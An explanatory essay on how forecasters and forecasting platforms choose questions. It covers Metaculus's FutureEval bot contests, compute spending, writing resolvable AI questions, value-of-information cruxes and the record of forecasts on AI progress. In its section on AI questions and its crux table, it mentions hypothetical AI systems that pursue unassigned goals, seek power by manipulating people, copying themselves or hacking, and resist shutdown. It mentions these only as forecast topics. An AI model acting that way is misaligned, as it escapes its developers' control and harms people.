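If skipping hopeless questions were a large part of forecasting skill, the best forecasters might answer fewer questions than the rest. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) studied whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently. They extended an item response model to include which questions each person chose, compared the result with a simpler model, and examined the assumption that a single underlying ability explains the data.

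Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones. Data on which questions people chose also improved the model's estimates of their ability, beyond what their forecasts already showed. Bo and colleagues found a similar link in the GJP data. Their ability estimates from the first three years predicted forecasters' activity and accuracy in the fourth year better than raw Brier scores did.

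This is evidence against the idea that good forecasters succeed by answering very few questions. It is weaker evidence about triage in the sense of spreading effort unevenly, because the number of questions someone answered doesn't show how long they spent on each. Someone can answer 100 questions, give 80 of them two minutes each and spend the rest of the month on the other 20. That person is doing triage well under the GJP's last wording of its guideline.

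The direction of cause is also unclear. Keen people may answer more questions and improve with practice, or skilled people may find more questions they can handle. The scoring may have contributed too, because filling in skipped questions with other forecasters' scores gives people who expect to beat the group a reason to answer more. People who answer many questions can also be in the habit of concentrating their effort. Chang and colleagues found that in the third year of the GJP, people who returned more often to each question were more accurate.

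Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could give forecasters new incentives to take part. But if a leaderboard counted answering many questions as a sign of ability, less able forecasters could look better by answering more of them. That could weaken the link between ability and number of questions answered, which the model depends on.

### FutureEval and the bots

Bots make it easy to answer every question. Metaculus runs a regular contest for them called FutureEval. Metaculus staff write and curate the questions, largely avoiding the entertainment questions that fill prediction markets, and some questions come from the main site. The spring 2026 tournament had 327 questions: 56% were yes-or-no, 31% numeric and 13% multiple choice, roughly the same mix as on the main site at the time. Metaculus annulled 30 and scored the other 297.

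Bot makers had little chance to pick questions by hand because Metaculus released a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes. Only the forecast standing when the question closed counted toward the score, so a bot couldn't gain by updating on news a week later. Much of how human forecasters triage, such as rechecking questions as the closing date approaches, didn't apply in this format.

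Metaculus says it can make questions almost as hard as it likes by making them more niche, more precise and longer term. That should keep bots from getting perfect scores but, as the GJP data showed, a harder question isn't necessarily a better test of skill. A narrow question about a published statistic may reward a bot for finding the right table. Setting the resolution date five years later may make a question so unpredictable that good and bad bots get much the same scores.

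To compare bots with people, Metaculus drew 99 of the 297 questions at random, apart from some scheduling constraints, and gave them to ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site. The forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. Metaculus compared their combined forecast with that of ten bots, which it had picked for their results on the other questions so that luck on the shared questions wouldn't affect which bots it chose.

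In spring 2026, the bot team scored −1.25 per question against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −1.25 is like giving 69.1% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 70%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

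The gap has since narrowed a little more. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Professionals took the top four places on the individual leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so most bots were still far behind.

The mix of questions affects these results. In spring the bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but ahead on numerical ones (+3.47). The bots might have won a tournament with only numerical questions, though these samples are small. ForecastBench, a rival benchmark, has only yes-or-no questions, half generated automatically from data series and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity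 with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several models as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark.

Ranking by the sum also affected the order of the bots. A bot called futuresearch had an average peer score good enough for the top five, but it came 41st because it forecast on only 51 questions. Metaculus's spring report doesn't explain the missing forecasts, which could as easily be due to a late start as to choice. Metaculus defends the ranking because a bot with few forecasts may have been lucky. manticAI came fourth with an average of 16.0 over 293 questions, ahead of Preseen-Chestnut, which averaged 18.3 over 228.

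### How much research to buy

Once a bot is running, one more forecast costs its maker very little, and a competent bot can expect to score above the zero it would get for skipping. The maker of one open-source bot, nostreambot, lost about 150 points by missing ten questions. A bad answer can also lose points, and the same bot lost 80 on a single question because it mixed up units. Nobody can tell in advance which question will trigger such a bug, so the remedy is to repair the bot rather than skip questions. The remaining decision is how much research and reasoning to buy for each question.

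In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, bots that won prizes made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the bottom half of the winners. These figures compare different bots, and people who spend more may also build better systems. The link was weaker in the spring 2026 survey. Among about 40 bots, the average peer score had a correlation of only 0.17 with cost per question and 0.20 with the number of calls, and neither was statistically significant.

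Eight pairs of Metaculus's own bots in the spring tournament provide better evidence that extra computation helps. The bots in each pair used the same model and prompt, but one was set to reason for longer, and it scored higher in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, the average peer score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. But the longer reasoning applied to every question, so the comparison can't show whether a bot could have saved money by using it only on some.

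At 2025 prices, bot makers had little reason to find out whether triage would help. Spending $1.40 instead of $0.50 on each of the 297 spring questions would have added about $267 in costs, in a tournament with $50,000 in prizes. Several makers said in the autumn survey that making fewer forecasts per question to save money had backfired. Triage would matter more to a company that wanted forecasts on 100,000 questions, or that used agents costing $50 a question.

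Metaculus compared 33 features with performance in spring, and none was about varying effort by difficulty. Metaculus's own bots make five forecasts with the same prompt on every question. The public description of GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, lists several research processes running in parallel but no step for deciding which questions should get more of them. Bots that run their own searches may well search longer on some questions than others, but the surveys don't measure whether they do so on the questions where it helps.

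The closest thing to triage in Metaculus's research summary is a system described by a researcher named Berman, in which a supervising model steps in when separate forecasts of the same question are far apart. Disagreement is an easy-to-get sign that a first pass has left something unsettled, but it is an imperfect guide to where more effort will help. Forecasts can differ widely on a question that no amount of research will settle, and they can agree because they all relied on the same misleading article.

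## How questions about AI are chosen

Forecasters and bots mostly choose among questions that other people have written. Those writers have already decided which uncertainties to ask about, and when the subject is AI, they often start from a worry too vague to forecast, such as the worry that AI systems will pursue goals their makers never gave them.

### Making the worry resolvable

Anyone can submit a question to Metaculus, where volunteer moderators review it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask writers to apply Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who sees the future could say definitively whether the event happened. The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example that struggles to pass. A clairvoyant could watch every AI system and still be unable to answer, because nobody has said what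 counts as a goal or how to tell one from another. Metaculus advises writers to replace such a question with several specific, testable ones.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned this worry into a more concrete question in *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group whose members include Tetlock. The question resolves yes if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI system costing more than $5 million because it has sought power, for example by acquiring significant resources, manipulating people, copying itself or hacking. Resolving it still takes some judgment, but people can usually confirm an attempted shutdown. The question is narrower than the worry, because it would resolve no if an AI pursued its own goals and its developers never noticed.

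Another option is to have a person or panel judge the outcome. In the 2015 class transcribed by Edge, Tetlock described asking forecasters whether a panel of experts would conclude that Russia had become more aggressive by the end of 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) mentions a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%. Metaculus's checklist for approving questions discourages questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because public figures under pressure often choose vague ones.

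### Dates and thresholds

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be clocklike. For example, forecasters don't need to do research to answer whether developers will shut down a power-seeking AI by next Friday. When the deadline was 2050, superforecasters gave an average probability of 38% and experts 54%. McCaslin and colleagues told their question writers to adjust any threshold, or drop any condition, that made yes or no too likely.

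People who wrote AI forecasting questions learned from their mistakes which questions were worth asking. In 2019 a group of them released a public database of 76 questions, with a list of common mistakes. One was to ask whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2021, when a threshold between about $30 billion and $1 trillion might have been interesting. Another was to ask when an AI would play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. Few researchers were working on this, so the answer depended mainly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try, and studying the technical difficulty would have helped a forecaster little.

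One question in the database avoided this problem. It asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021, and it also allowed a yes if a council of experts was 95% sure that a competent lab could build one. That made the question a better measure of what AI could do, but it also meant relying on judges.

Metaculus publishes no triage rule telling writers to avoid questions that are too easy or too hard to predict. Its main focus areas include forecasts ten or more years ahead, a range at which Tetlock and Gardner would expect many questions to be too hard. It does reject most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, but this is to save the staff's time, not the forecasters'. It also rejects questions that could spread dangerous information, such as how to build a bioweapon, regardless of how predictable they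 are.

A platform has reasons to be less selective than a forecaster. A hopeless question does the site almost no harm because anyone can skip it, but nobody can answer a good question that the site has rejected. Some people can also predict further ahead than others, so moderators would have trouble deciding which questions are hopeless for everyone. A question about 2040 will become a one-year question in 2039, and by then the site will have a long record of what people expected. Metaculus describes itself as a record of past predictions as much as a tracker of current information.

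### Splitting a large question

Good Judgment, Tetlock's forecasting company, uses what it calls question clusters, which are sets of narrow questions that together help answer a broad one. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, gives an example in Luckbox magazine that starts with what market conditions will look like after the pandemic, which is too broad to forecast. A narrower question, what the average US tariff on Chinese imports will be on January 31, 2022, is much easier to handle but of little use to a business by itself, so Good Judgment adds other questions on subjects such as politics, finance and security.

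Metaculus has done something similar with AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and set off an arms race between the US and China. In *Forecast AI 2027*, ChristianWilliams (2025) announced a series of questions on milestones in the scenario, covering AI capabilities, the race between countries and government oversight, and users can suggest more. Someone who doubts the scenario as a whole can then see which parts other forecasters also doubt.

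Combining the answers into a forecast for the whole scenario is harder. Five independent milestones with an 80% chance each will all happen only about a third of the time, so a scenario can be unlikely even if every step looks probable. The milestones in an AI scenario are also not independent, because faster progress would make many of them more likely at once.

At the Edge class, the political scientist Margaret Levi raised a related objection to Tetlock's own example, a cluster of questions on whether China would become more aggressive. The questions covered clashes around disputed islands, fishing rights and defence spending. Levi pointed out that each event might be a brief response to something local, and that together they might not show that the country was becoming more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that they didn't have to, but he thought they could still shift the probabilities one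 way or the other.

### Whether answerable questions matter

The main objection to choosing tractable questions is that they may not be the important ones. Tetlock compared this to the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. He called it a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question has a clear answer by a certain date, but policymakers care about large matters, such as the stability of the eurozone, that can't be used as tournament questions as they stand.

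Forecasters can use value of information to check whether a small question is relevant to a large one. It measures how much learning the answer to the small question is expected to shift or improve the forecast on the large one. A small question that resolves earlier and would shift beliefs about the large one is called a crux.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will cause some particular disaster. A crux has a 20% chance of resolving yes, which would raise the forecast to 30%. A no would lower it to 5%. The expected squared shift is

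0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.010

Another question has even odds, but its answer would move the forecast only to 11% or 9%. Its expected squared shift is 0.0001, a hundred times smaller.

McCaslin and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy instead, which for a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit for a forecast of 50%, 0.469 bits for a forecast of 10%, and 0 at certainty. The value of information is the expected fall in entropy. Dividing it by the starting entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove.

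| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Expected fall in entropy | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.064 bits | 13.6% |
| Even-odds question | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.0008 bits | 0.2% |

The crux affects the forecast of the disaster more than the even-odds question does, though the even-odds question is more uncertain and might be more fun to forecast. If research raises the chance of yes on the crux by 20 percentage points, the forecast of the disaster rises from 10% to 15%. The same increase on the even-odds question raises it only to 10.4%.

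A crux can have high value of information even if it is too unpredictable to forecast. Researching it beforehand would be wasted effort, but learning the answer would still be informative. Someone monitoring a risk might therefore want to track questions that a forecaster should spend almost no time on.

### Asking experts for cruxes

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce better cruxes about AI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100, then named plausible events that would change that probability. A team turned these events into 75 resolvable questions.

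Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions. The team kept the promising questions, plus two from the bottom half as a check. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely a yes was and how a yes would change their forecast of extinction. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. The table gives some of the results.

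| Question | Source | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling, going online or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | Interviews | 1.59% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | Platforms | 0.27% |
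| AI agents make purchases on their own | Interviews | 0.02% |
| A language model reaches a set standard at chess | Platforms | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions with full ratings scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

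This comparison favours the interviews. Most of their questions had already passed a filter for informativeness, partly based on the same superforecasters' judgments, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. People often like a question because the event interests them, and the platforms weren't trying to maximise value of information. One person can also dominate an average of eight. The high score for AI systems that stop people from voting or travelling came mostly from one superforecaster, who gave that event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

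A crux can also be worth more to some forecasters than to others. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the 11 experts who completed a separate survey put it at 16.8%. Learning whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 would remove 14.7% of the experts' uncertainty, the highest figure in their survey, but only 0.37% of the superforecasters'. On average, the superforecasters were slightly less worried about extinction if the world did still lack one, perhaps because it might then have no artificial general intelligence at all.

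These figures measure how people expect to change their minds, but people may react differently when the events happen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the 2030 questions resolve. The process is also expensive, so they suggest having language models write or filter the questions.

### Cruxes written by AI systems

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested how well language models can do this. They gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to ten news articles on each. The questions were about world events in general rather than AI. For each question, a model had to write a crux that would resolve within a given 30-day window. Another AI system determined whether and when each crux had resolved, and agreed with human checkers 92.6% of the time.

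Dai and colleagues then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. If the price moved from *p* to *p*′, the crux scored

*p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its expected value equals the expected fall in entropy, provided prices behave like well-calibrated beliefs. A move from 10% to 30% scores 0.222 bits, and a move from 10% to 5% scores 0.024 bits. Weighted by the 20% and 80% chances in the earlier example, the two scores again average 0.064 bits. Cruxes that nobody could resolve scored zero.

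| Source of the crux | Average score (bits) | Equivalent price move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | to about 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | to about 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | to about 57% |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 | to about 55% |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | to about 71% |

The other five models scored between 0.009 and 0.012, not significantly better than a random moment. The best moment in hindsight is an unrealistic target because it partly depends on surprises nobody could have predicted. Models with greater general capability tended to score higher (correlation 0.90), so newer models may well do better. Dai and colleagues couldn't fairly test the latest models because they might have learned the outcomes in training.

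A small change of wording could ruin a good crux. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. Police arrested two suspects on October 25, and the market moved enough for the first crux to score 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted to the arrests, and the second crux scored 0.002 bits.

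Prices also move for unrelated reasons, so a crux can be credited with a price change caused by other news that day. To check that the cruxes were useful, Dai and colleagues gave three other AI models the cruxes and their answers, then asked them to forecast the original questions. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only a little, perhaps because many were about public announcements rather than actions.

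### The record on AI progress

Choosing questions well also requires knowing which ones people can forecast. Tetlock said in 2015 that this is very difficult to judge in advance, and that the correlation between experts' judgments of predictability and actual predictability might reach 0.25. A correlation of that size explains about 6% of the variation.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by the time of the 2025 report. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

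| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. He joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% by the end of 2025.

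*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and a follow-up for 2023 in which they did so again. If such questions were too unpredictable for effort to help, we would expect forecasters to miss in both directions. Underestimates within a single year wouldn't prove much, since one unexpected speed-up can raise scores on every test at once, but repeating the error for several years suggests a bias that forecasters could have corrected.

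The experts' better results on AI also suggest that knowledge helped. If each group's probability is treated as a single forecast, the experts' log scores on the four tests were on average about 104 points better than the superforecasters' (on Metaculus's scale). But the experts may have done better because they were more optimistic about technology. On climate, where progress was slower than expected, they did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

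Extending the current trend might have worked better than either group's forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, argues that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that longer-term progress in many technologies has been impressively regular. On average across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. That average includes questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that moved slowly, so it doesn't show that the trend rule would have got the AI questions right.

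Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. More calculation would not have resolved that uncertainty. Second, Todd underestimated how quickly scores rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10% to 20% is the same step as going from 2% to 4%. Todd could have avoided this error by spending a few minutes with a graph. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

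So the benchmark questions look more like predictable questions that people answered badly than like unpredictable ones. The case for predictability is weaker for breakthroughs. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because solving hard problems with known answers might be very different from having new ideas. Forecasters had no score to extrapolate, and it is hard to say what they would have found with an extra week of research.

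Forecasters did better on other AI questions. Most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people six hours, and that forecast seems on track. AI progress, like oil prices, is too broad a subject to call predictable or unpredictable as a whole.

Some of the errors would have been avoidable even if the questions were cloudlike. A forecaster who can't tell which of two trends will continue can give a range wide enough to include both. Todd's ranges for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too narrow to include the actual results.
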